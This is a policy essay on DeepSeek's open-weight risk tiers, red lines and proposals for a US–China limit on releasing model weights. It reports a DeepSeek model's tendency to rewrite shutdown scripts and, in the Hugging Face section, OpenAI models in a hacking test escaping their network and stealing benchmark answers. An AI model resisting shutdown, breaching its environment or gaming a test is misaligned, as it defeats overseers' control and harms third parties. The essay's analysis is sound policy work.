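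A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, had looked for public safety frameworks at eight developers and found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek had reportedly assessed the dangers of its models in private but had not released the results (Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). The new policy is still an internal framework (每日经济新闻, *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策*, 2026), so DeepSeek can change it.

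### Four areas of risk and two channels

DeepSeek tests for cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) explains what each one covers. For cyberattacks, the concern is large-scale attacks. For chemical and biological risks, it is whether a model makes a weapon easier to design, obtain, release or spread. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying decision-makers whose choices have major consequences.

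Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. The policy's examples include a model copying itself, seeking power and resisting changes to its goals (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). Concordia AI and Z.ai had left this danger out of their list of open-weight risks, but DeepSeek tests for it whether or not it plans to publish a model's weights.

In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Whether safeguards are sufficient depends on how people access the model, so DeepSeek assesses its website and API separately from downloadable weights. Approval for one does not carry over to the other, so a model could be safe enough to offer online but too dangerous to release for download.

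Before publishing weights, DeepSeek tests the model with its service-side safeguards switched off but its trained refusals still in place. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to retrain an open model for harmful uses and then test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. News accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no such retraining, so a model might score low in biology only because it refused to answer.

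### The three tiers

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers, separately for each area of risk. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available for download and with the leading closed models available through an API. If *s* is the new model's score in one area, *O* the best open model's score and *F* the best closed model's score, the tiers are

$$
\text{tier}=\begin{cases}\text{L1} & \text{if } s<O\\ \text{L2} & \text{if } O\le s<F\\ \text{L3} & \text{if } s\ge F\end{cases}
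$$

DeepSeek uses several tests and its experts' judgement, so a single score is a simplification. The table lists the requirements for publishing weights, based mainly on *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

| Tier | Compared with other models | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | The model must pass the usual safety assessment |
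| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, but below the closed frontier | DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards, consider a staged release and get its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Level with the closed frontier or above it | The red-line analysis must show a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and the committee must approve |

程 lists the test without service-side safeguards as a condition for L2. 赵 and 观察者网 report that DeepSeek runs this test on every model it plans to publish, which would include L1.

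TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that a model's overall ranking does not decide its tier. This is sensible, because a model can be mediocre at most things and still be the best at hacking. DeepSeek cannot publish only the harmless part of a model's weights, so a model that reached L3 in hacking alone would have to meet the L3 conditions.

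L2 and L3 differ mainly in their default. DeepSeek can release an L2 model if it meets the conditions, but it keeps an L3 model private unless it can show that the model is safe enough.

At L2, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that keep working after release. Filtering the training data is the obvious candidate, and DeepSeek says it already cleans and filters its training text. It also relies on its licence and terms of use to forbid the harms it tests for. But according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which places no limits on how people use them. DeepSeek would need a different licence for the prohibition to cover those models once downloaded.

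If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the capability may be realistic for some biological knowledge, but Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro suggests that it would often not be enough for hacking.

### The ethics committee

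DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee of at least seven members to oversee the policy. The members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. The committee approves L2 and L3 releases, reviews major changes to the policy, and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents.

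DeepSeek also requires the teams that test models to be independent of the teams that release them. That should make it harder for a product manager with a launch date to pressure the testers. But the committee includes product staff and managers, and nobody outside the company has a guaranteed seat.

### The red lines

DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published in July 2026. A red line is an outcome that the framework defines as unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a red line and that its developer should strengthen safeguards.

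The framework has five sets of red lines: hacking, biological threats, chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. These match DeepSeek's four areas, except that DeepSeek groups biology and chemistry together. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory used version 1.0 to assess models in seven areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists several forms of loss of control separately, including self-replication and collusion between models.

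An assessor judges how close a model is to a red line by considering three elements together. The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including any monitoring. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless user or the model itself. The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible.

The framework focuses mainly on bottleneck capabilities, which decide whether an attempt succeeds. Suppose novices can already find instructions for growing a virus but fail because they cannot work out what went wrong in the laboratory. A model that explains the instructions more clearly would help them little, but one that diagnoses failed experiments could help them a great deal.

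All three elements look worse when a developer publishes the weights, as Tse and colleagues explain in their companion framework for open models.

| Element | Model on the developer's service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The developer can filter and record requests | Anyone can run the model without monitoring |
| Threat source | The developer can block a suspicious user | Any user, including a skilled team that can retrain the model |
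| Enabling capability | What the model can do with its safeguards on | The most that a well-resourced group could get out of it |

The same model can therefore cross a red line when released for download even if it doesn't when offered as a service. Tse and colleagues wrote the companion because many procedures in version 2.0 assume that the developer keeps control of the model. For example, version 2.0 relies on checking customers' identities and filtering requests to manage models that have crossed a yellow line. DeepSeek's separate assessment of open weights partly corrects for this assumption.

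The companion adds a fourth element, society's ability to withstand the harm. According to 观察者网, DeepSeek's analysis uses only the original three. The fourth could still matter a good deal for an L2 decision on hacking.

### How the tiers move

The tiers depend on other companies' models, so a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each model gets a single hacking score from 0 to 100. The best open model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80. DeepSeek has three unpublished models that score 58, 70 and 82.

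| Event | Best open model | Best closed model | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 80 | The 58 is L1, the 70 is L2 and the 82 is L3 |
| DeepSeek publishes the 70 | 70 | 80 | Another lab's 69 is L1 |
| A stronger closed model comes out | 70 | 95 | DeepSeek's 82 is L2 |
| Another lab publishes an 85 | 85 | 95 | DeepSeek's 82 is L1 |

The other lab's model, which scored 69, would have been rated L2 before DeepSeek published its own. If that lab followed the same rules, it could now skip the red-line analysis. DeepSeek's model, which scored 82, moves from the strictest tier to the loosest without becoming any less dangerous. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Chinese open models had the same weakness.

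Now suppose the red-line analysis finds that any open model scoring 75 or more would cross the red line for hacking. At the start, DeepSeek could publish the model that scored 70 but would have to withhold the one that scored 82. When the stronger closed model comes out, the model that scored 82 drops to L2, but DeepSeek still withholds it because the red line, unlike the tiers, doesn't move when closed models improve.

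That protection fails in the last row. Once another lab has carelessly published a model that scores 85, DeepSeek's model, which scores 82, counts as L1 and does not need a red-line analysis, the closest examination, even though it is seven points over the line. DeepSeek's more general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk would still apply. Its assessors would also have to record how much the release adds to existing risk and how much it contributes to the total over time, which might alert them to the problem.

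DeepSeek could close this gap by checking every model against the red line, or at least every model above a fixed score, so that small models could still go through quickly.

Moonshot's two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro show how the tiers would work in practice. If DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was then the strongest open model at hacking, the published version of Kimi would have been L1 and the version trained with the cyberattack material would have been at least L2. Only the second would have needed a red-line analysis.

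Whether a DeepSeek model falls in the top tier also depends on what American companies and officials do. If a closed model with a score of 95 were withdrawn, as Fable 5 was in June, and the next best scored 80, a DeepSeek model with a score of 82 could return to L3. Delays to new closed models would also make DeepSeek face the L3 conditions sooner as its own models improved, while faster American releases would relax those conditions. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

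### How DeepSeek measures the frontier

DeepSeek generally has to test American closed models through their public services, where filters may block requests about hacking or biology. A refused request looks like a failure, so the closed model appears weaker than it is. If filters reduced the best closed model's score from 80 to 68 in the invented example, DeepSeek's 70 would count as L3 instead of L2. This error leads to too much caution, but failing to bring out everything DeepSeek's own model can do would lead to too little.

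Chance can also decide the tier of a model close to the boundary. Suppose the scores of 58 and 60 are percentages on a test of 100 tasks, and that the two models' results are independent. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

$$
100\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times0.42}{100}+\frac{0.60\times0.40}{100}}\approx 7
$$

percentage points. A difference of two points therefore says almost nothing about which model is better. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and not on fixed numerical limits, which at least allows it to treat such a model as L2. It also allows DeepSeek to treat the model as L1.

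Another weakness is that a strong tendency to misbehave does not raise a model's tier if ability decides it. 刘 and 观察者网 describe the tiers as a comparison of abilities or test scores, although 程 describes L1 in terms of lower risk. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 trailed the best open models in every area that Concordia AI tested, so it would probably have been L1 in all of them, despite its tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts. DeepSeek's ordinary assessment does cover tendencies, but the model would not have needed the committee's approval.

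### A safety margin that only DeepSeek can see

The decision on an L3 model depends on the safety margin, the distance between the remaining risk and the red line. DeepSeek has not set a minimum margin that outsiders could check, and 程 says that measuring the margin is one of the policy's unsolved problems.

The size of the margin matters because the estimate of risk is uncertain. In the invented example, the model scoring 70 was five points below the red line. If the testers could be wrong by eight points, the model's true score might be 78, which is over the line. DeepSeek's assessors have to record their uncertainty and its sources, along with the likelihood and severity of each harm. A cautious committee would require a margin larger than the uncertainty, but a less cautious one could approve the model and record a margin of five.

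DeepSeek has promised to publish some of this reasoning. In the model card (the description that accompanies a model) for every release, it will confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why it released the model. This is more than many open developers provide. But DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full analysis of the margin, so readers may not learn how close the committee's decision was.

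Outsiders can check DeepSeek's tiers fairly well. American testers already compare Chinese open models with American closed ones, and could object if DeepSeek called a model L1 when it was clearly the strongest open model at hacking. They cannot check the margin in the same way. METR had a similar problem when OpenAI kept its criteria for gpt-oss private.

DeepSeek also assesses its own models, and it does so when it has the most to gain from a favourable result. An L3 model would match or beat the best closed models in at least one area, and publishing it would bring enormous attention. DeepSeek has no large cloud business that would let it profit from keeping the model closed. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly follow their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests.

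Outside testing before release would help. Concordia AI could do it, and has already tested a DeepSeek model. But it also helped write the red lines, and DeepSeek paid for that test. A second tester with no part in the framework would make a favourable result more convincing.

### DeepSeek's case for openness

DeepSeek begins the policy by committing to keep publishing weights. Its reasons are mostly familiar: faster research and innovation, outside scrutiny, local control of data, and defences that do not depend on a single provider.

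The list follows the opening of Tse and colleagues' framework almost point for point, which suggests that DeepSeek drew on it. DeepSeek adds that it wants to manage the risks of open weights while preserving their value, and that it does not regard openness itself as a risk.

These are good arguments for open models in general, but weaker ones for publishing every model. A hospital that wants to keep patient records in-house can usually do so with an L1 model. Many researchers can work with one too, though those studying the newest abilities need a model that has them. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that the benefits explain why openness matters but do not settle whether a developer should publish a particular frontier model.

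The strongest argument for releasing more capable models is that a company under attack may need a model as good as the attacker's to defend itself. DeepSeek could offer an L3 model through its API instead, but filters might block this work, as they did for Hugging Face, and some companies could not send DeepSeek their code.

Withholding a model would also hurt DeepSeek's users abroad more than casual users of its chatbot. ChinaTechNews notes that organisations running DeepSeek's models on their own machines could be left with older or less capable versions. Some would presumably switch to another company's open model.

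### The missing document

On 4 December, 观察者网 reported that the policy was no longer in the transparency section of DeepSeek's website, and published screenshots of the page from both days. DeepSeek has given no known explanation, and there are no known reports that it has restored the document. ChinaTechNews still described the policy as DeepSeek's current plan in an article dated 6 December, without mentioning the removal.

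The company may have found a mistake, or may have wanted to calm developers who read the policy as a first step towards ending its open releases. Officials could have objected to a company announcing its own limits while the export list was still a draft. No public evidence favours any of these explanations.

DeepSeek took down its published summary of an internal policy, but it has not necessarily dropped the policy itself. Its next model card should be better evidence, since DeepSeek promised in the policy that each card would state the risks assessed and the reasons for release.

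## Proposals for a joint limit on open-weight release

DeepSeek's policy binds only DeepSeek, so if the company withheld a dangerous model, another lab could publish one just as dangerous a month later. A limit shared by the American and Chinese governments would cover most of the developers able to release such a model. Proposals for reaching a shared limit differ mainly on whether to aim for a threshold soon or to compare tests first.

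### Proposals that lead to a threshold

The simplest proposal is Yoshua Bengio's, from July 2026, to evaluate open models and withhold those above a threshold of risk. It does not specify where negotiators should set the threshold. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 that month showed how much this choice matters, since K3 would have passed under some plausible limits and failed under others.

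Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper had described in The Wire China in June how the two countries might agree on such a line. They would start with a technical working group of experts from both countries, which would take advice from leading developers and meet regularly to share concerns and methods. If that went well, the group could draw up standards for high-risk open models and eventually red lines for both open and closed models.

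Loke and Casper consider open weights an unusually good subject for two governments that distrust each other, because researchers anywhere can download an open model and check it against a standard, which they cannot do with a closed one. Both governments also want open models to flourish, and a disaster involving one would turn public opinion against open models in both countries. Loke had earlier co-authored *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which looked for shared ground by comparing more than 40 policy and company documents. But when asked whether China might stop allowing open releases at the frontier, she told Reuters that "the bar for doing so is high."

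Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed compulsory testing in a statement the company published on 27 July. Only sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, would have to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He opposes a blanket ban on open weights and wants the tests to determine whether a given model is too risky. He added that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

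Amodei thinks biological weapons are the most likely subject for cooperation, because China would suffer from them too. In September he told the UN Security Council that countries should start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's promises. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the session.

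A limit on biological capabilities would probably also be easier for Chinese companies to meet than a limit on hacking, because filtering training data works better for biology.

### Comparing tests first

Several American experts would leave thresholds for later. Just before the Beijing summit, Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the two countries should begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares this to crash-testing cars, except that AI tests are not yet standardised and models keep changing after release. The two sides could, for example, discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave. Singer is more hopeful than after the 2024 Geneva talks because Shanghai AI Laboratory has since run its own tests for extreme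 risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results resembled his company's.

In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose an even more modest exchange. Under this "parallel" approach, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, each government would explain how it tests models and reduces risks. The two governments would not negotiate, and neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. Release restrictions might come up eventually, once the two sides trusted each other more. MacCarthy and Schonander also warn Washington not to use safety talks to push China away from open models, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry.

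At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan said technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding limits, and gave building secure test environments as an example. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable model and replied, "The short answer is no." According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and lacked the data needed for such negotiations.

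Even an exchange about testing can reveal too much. Singer would keep the two sides from sharing the prompts that draw sensitive data out of a model, or the specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into one. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, worried that participants in unofficial expert meetings might reveal how to build more dangerous systems, or how capable their own country's systems already are. They rated discussion of red lines and safety-testing rules as fairly low-risk. That is encouraging for a threshold, because two governments need not show each other every test to agree on what a model must not be able to do. Biology would still be difficult, since the tests themselves can contain dangerous information.

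Going slowly gives open models time to improve. Singer predicted in May that Chinese models would soon have abilities comparable to Claude Mythos's. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, and anyone could download it. If an exchange took two years to build trust, several more generations of models would be released without a joint limit. The governments could reduce that risk by writing a provisional threshold at the same time as the tests.

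### McGuire's case for pressure first

Chris McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that both countries have an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities. But he thinks China cares more about catching up with the United States and would use safety talks to ask for chips, as it did in Geneva. He expects China to refuse any meaningful limit, or to sign one and break it, as long as it believes it can catch up.

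He proposes "maximum pressure", which means closing the gaps in American chip controls until the American lead over China grows from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He estimates that Chinese firms will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so he thinks tighter controls would hurt China. In his view, if China were far behind and worried about American AI, it would accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States, and would fear being caught cheating.

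MacCarthy and Schonander reply to McGuire that the talks should not aim at limits on either country's AI. Their reply overstates the disagreement, because McGuire did not expect the first talks to produce such limits either. Like them, he wanted a narrow dialogue on safety that excluded export controls. But he would tighten those controls outside the talks, partly to force a later agreement, while MacCarthy and Schonander want safety talks kept free of any attempt to limit China's capabilities.

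A longer American lead would help open-weight safety by giving defenders more time before an open model matched the best closed one. It is less clear that a longer lead would bring China to an agreement. McGuire himself reports that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and a wider gap would confirm that suspicion. His main historical example also offers little support, because he credits the American–Soviet agreements of 1963 to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, not to one side's growing lead.

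McGuire also says any agreement would be "impossible to verify", which is a serious objection to a limit on developing models but a much weaker one to a limit on publishing them.

### What each government could check, and when

Nobody can publish a model's weights in secret. If a company in either country broke a release limit, the other country's testers could download the model the same day. This is the advantage Loke and Casper have in mind. But by the time the testers had a result, other people would have copies too.

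By contrast, there is still time to prevent the release of a withheld model, but a foreign government can't measure the model unless its owner agrees. The table shows what each kind of promise would let the other government check.

| Promise | What the other government could check | When |
|---|---|---|
| No published model exceeds the limit | It could download and test every leading model | After release |
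| The developer tests each model before publishing | It could repeat the reported tests on the weights, or watch the originals if invited | Usually after release |
| Each leading model is available online for a fixed period before its weights | It could test the hosted model, with the developer's filters in place | Before release |
| A model over the limit stays private | It could see whether the weights had appeared, but could not measure the model without consent | Continuously |
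| A closed model stays behind safeguards | It could test the public service, but not uses inside the company or the government | While the service runs |
| A developer stops training stronger models | Very little without inspectors or company records | Uncertain |

The third promise may be the most useful, because it would let foreign testers assess a model before its weights are released without having to ask the developer for special access. Moonshot has already done something close to this. It launched K3 eleven days before its deadline for publishing the weights, and British and American testers published their assessment in between. It offered K3.1 Pro through an API twelve days before releasing the weights.

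Twelve days online before the weights are released is probably too short for outside testing. AISI's assessment of K3.1 Pro is dated 8 December, 46 days after the model went online and more than a month after its weights came out. If the two governments had set a limit that K3.1 Pro exceeded, the assessment would have come too late to stop the release. An online period of two or three months would give testers a better chance, but they still couldn't retrain the model as an attacker would, and the developer's filters might hide some of its abilities. The developer could solve both problems by giving a few outside testers unfiltered access.

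The testers would also need to know that the model the developer later released was the one they had tested. If they had received the model's files, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Anyone could compare it with the hash of the released weights. If the testers had used only an API, they could compare the two models' answers, which is weaker evidence but would expose a large change.

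A release limit would not require either government to reveal what its private models can do. That makes it easier to accept, but it also means the limit would not address Amodei's greatest worry, that a government will secretly train a powerful model for its army or police. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* objects that formal agreements can constrain the side that honours them and so help a side that cheats. This objection applies less to open release, because the honest side would quickly find out about a violation. It might still have trouble proving who was responsible if someone uploaded stolen weights anonymously.

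### The unequal cost of a limit

Because the strongest American models are mostly closed, a limit on open weights would mainly affect Chinese companies, which have a growing number of users to lose. Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic on the OpenRouter service in February 2026 to a majority in September, according to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026). In poorer countries, their share was about two thirds.

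A simple game with invented numbers shows why this matters. In it, keeping dangerous open models off the internet gives each country 4 points, but only if both impose the limit, since a model published in one country is available in the other. The United States loses 1 point by imposing the limit, and China loses 5. Each result below is relative to having no limits.

| | China limits releases | China does not |
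|---|---|---|
| **The United States limits releases** | US +3, China −1 | US −1, China 0 |
| **The United States does not** | US 0, China −5 | US 0, China 0 |

China does better without a limit on open-weight release, whatever the United States does. The United States knows this and has no reason to adopt a limit alone, so neither country acts. Yet if both adopted limits, their combined payoff would rise by 2 points. In principle, the United States could offer China a concession in exchange and still benefit. With these numbers, the concession would have to be worth more than 1 point to China and reduce the United States' payoff by less than 3.

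The game leaves out a lot. For example, if China acted alone, American companies would gain some of its customers, which would tempt Washington to let China go first. A serious attack inside China would also change the points assigned to it. If Beijing came to value safety at 6 points instead of 4, it would gain from a joint limit without any concession. McGuire considers a similar possibility, an AI version of the missile crisis, but thinks it would be reckless to wait for one.

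### What Washington could offer

The next table adds three possible concessions to the case in which both countries limit releases. The values are again invented.

| Concession | Worth to China | Cost to the US | Result if both limit releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | US +3, China −1 |
| Advanced chips | 4 | 5 | US −2, China +3 |
| Defensive access to withheld models | 2 | 1 | US +2, China +1 |
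| Matching limits on closed models | 2 | 2 | US +1, China +1 |

China would probably like chips best in return for a release limit. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests at the September summit. But American experts who agree on little else reject the trade. Singer would refuse any deal of "chips for safety", MacCarthy and Schonander say Washington should not contemplate one, and McGuire and Amodei want the controls tightened. More chips would help China train stronger models of every kind, including secret ones that a release limit wouldn't cover. A smaller sale could still work in theory. If it benefited China by 2 points and harmed the United States by 2.5, both would gain slightly from the overall deal, so the case against chips depends on how dangerous Washington thinks they are.

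Defensive access would let Chinese banks, hospitals and software companies use a restricted model to find flaws in their own systems. Beijing has reason to want this access because, as The Next Web observed, it cannot download the model it fears most. Anthropic included no Chinese institutions in Project Glasswing, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. They quote the consultant Paul Triolo, who said such access was "politically radioactive" in Washington.

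The two countries could share the software flaws their models find instead of the models themselves. Mythos Preview and MiniMax's M4 have both found serious flaws in widely used software, much of which runs in both countries. Each government could arrange for prompt, private reports to the software's maintainers, wherever they are. This would reveal far less than giving access to the models. Attackers could still use a list of unrepaired flaws, so the reports should go to the maintainers and not to the other country's intelligence services.

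Matching limits on closed models come closest to what Beijing has asked for in public. At the end of August, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian demanded that American companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any substantive talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It also wanted genuine security threats to be distinguished from technological competition. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This proposal is a more promising sign than the tone of the post, although neither is an official offer.

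The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the demand for equal treatment, noting that Washington restricted American models in June and left Chinese open-weight models out of its voluntary framework. But the framework is secret, and the independent audits the Center cites come from an Illinois law that doesn't require them until 2028. Chinese officials would probably want a firmer commitment. An agreement could require closed models above the same threshold to pass the same tests, stay behind safeguards and have their weights protected against theft. Chinese testers could check only part of this from outside, and checking the rest would require access that American companies have not offered.

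Any such deal would also need someone to run it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has a body with clear authority to judge the most capable models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Opponents of a limit often cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It began inside OpenAI, during a test of how well several of the company's models could carry out complex cyberattacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. To measure their full ability, the company had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the filters it applies to public use.

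The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym. They broke into Hugging Face's database and took the answers.

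Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the company's side. A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads, and the intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the public models on its site.

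The staff had to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions to understand what had happened. They first tried closed models, which blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. None of the stolen credentials in the logs had to leave the company.

Hugging Face published this account on 16 July without knowing whose model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own. It also gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders, which relaxes some restrictions for approved users, but the main analysis was over by then.

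Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that "the biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). He meant both the gap between attackers and defenders and the gap between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

The incident strongly supports part of his argument. Closed models can escape their developer's control, and their filters can fail defenders when they most need help. But some retellings go further than the evidence. Roytburg writes that Hugging Face fought the attack with a Chinese model, whereas according to the company's own account, it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the logs. The company also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

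In the July incident, Hugging Face also did not need the most dangerous open model available today. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 and much worse than Mythos 5. A limit set at the level of Mythos 5 would still have let anyone download GLM-5.2. The incident is therefore better evidence for keeping good open models available than for publishing every model, though a more sophisticated attack might require a stronger model to analyze.

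### The case against any limit

The broadest statement of the case is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face signed it, among others. OpenAI also signed, two days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as an opponent. The letter admits that developers lose control of released weights and that altered copies are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models comparable to their attackers' and that many teams with an open model will find more flaws than a few companies working alone.

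The letter's other main argument is that if only a few companies hold the most advanced models, a failure or theft at one of them could affect everyone, and the rest of the world would depend on their decisions. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June made this concern hard to dismiss.

Closed developers would also benefit from a limit. Axios reports that critics such as David Sacks fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Roytburg similarly argues that well-funded companies could most easily afford the extensive testing that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman favour. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

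Amodei replied to the letter three days after it appeared. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but doubted that access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute even if everyone had the same model.

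The best reason for treating biology separately is that a hospital can't protect its patients in advance against an unknown virus. In cybersecurity, a defender with a strong model can often repair a flaw soon after finding it, and the same repair can protect millions of computers. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would be sensible for a product that a company could recall, but open weights can't be recalled once harm has been demonstrated.

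The concern that a limit would concentrate power is harder to address with testing. A threshold high enough to leave most open models unrestricted would reduce the problem, and exempting less capable models, as Amodei suggests, would spare start-ups and universities the cost of testing. But a handful of companies would still own the few models above the threshold, which might be the most important ones. Programmes for trusted defenders help only the people a company or government selects.

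### Delayed release

A delay would make the concentration of power temporary. Defenders would use the model online first, as Z.ai's partners did with GLM-5.3, and the developer would publish the weights once the danger had fallen. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* favours a tiered approach, in which release depends on whether a model at a given level of capability is safe under current conditions. A model refused release this year could therefore be approved later.

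How much a delay achieves depends on how quickly people install repairs. If a share *r* of the computers that are still vulnerable gets fixed each month, the share left after *t* months is

$$(1-r)^t$$

If half of the vulnerable systems are fixed each month, about 6% would still be vulnerable after four months. If only a fifth are fixed each month, as might happen with old hospital equipment, 41% would remain after four months and 21% after seven. These figures cover only flaws that defenders have already found, and an attacker with the published model may find others. Delaying release by a few months would also do little against biological weapons.

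A company that delays releasing a model's weights alone may lose users to a rival that doesn't, and the rival's model will be just as available to attackers. An agreement between the two governments would help most with this problem. If American and Chinese developers all had to wait the same time before releasing the weights of models above the same threshold, none would lose users to the others by waiting.

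A delay would also hurt China less than a permanent limit, since its companies could sell the model through their own services in the meantime and still win users with the open version later. Suppose China lost 2 points instead of 5, and the delay kept 3 of the 4 points of safety. China would then gain 1 point and the United States 2, with no chips or other concessions. Each government would still want to be sure that the other would keep its side of the agreement, but they could check this fairly easily, because anyone can see when a model goes online and when its weights appear.

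## Who should set and enforce the limit

Under a shared waiting period, someone has to decide which models must wait. This could be the developer, a national agency in each country, the platforms that host weights, or an international body. The table gives a rough rating of each option as of early December 2026.

| Decider | Expertise | Authority | Independence | Speed | Acceptance in the other country |
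|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest | Can withhold its own models | Low | Days to weeks | Low without outside tests |
| National agency | Good, but in different offices from the power to decide | Potentially the strongest | Exposed to politics | Weeks to months | Low alone, better if both countries have one |
| Hosting platform | Mixed | Covers only its own servers | Moderate | Hours, once someone else has judged the model | Low if the rules are American |
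| International body | Little so far | None over releases | Depends on its members | Years to set up | Low in Washington for the one that exists |

### Developers

Asia Society points out that the people who know most about a frontier model work in small teams at the company that built it. They may learn of a dangerous ability weeks before anyone else, and they can hold a model back without waiting for a new law. But their employer usually wants to launch the model. Even DeepSeek's ethics committee consists of the company's own staff and managers, and outside experts take part only by invitation.

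A developer's decision to withhold a model is easier to trust than its decision to publish one, because a developer usually loses users by withholding. An agreement could therefore let developers withhold any model on their own judgement, but require a second opinion before they publish one near the threshold.

### National agencies

A government agency could give that second opinion, but neither country has one that can both judge a frontier model and decide on its release. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes the same gap from Beijing and adds that much of the knowledge is outside government, in companies and universities.

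The table draws mainly on Asia Society's account of what each body holds.

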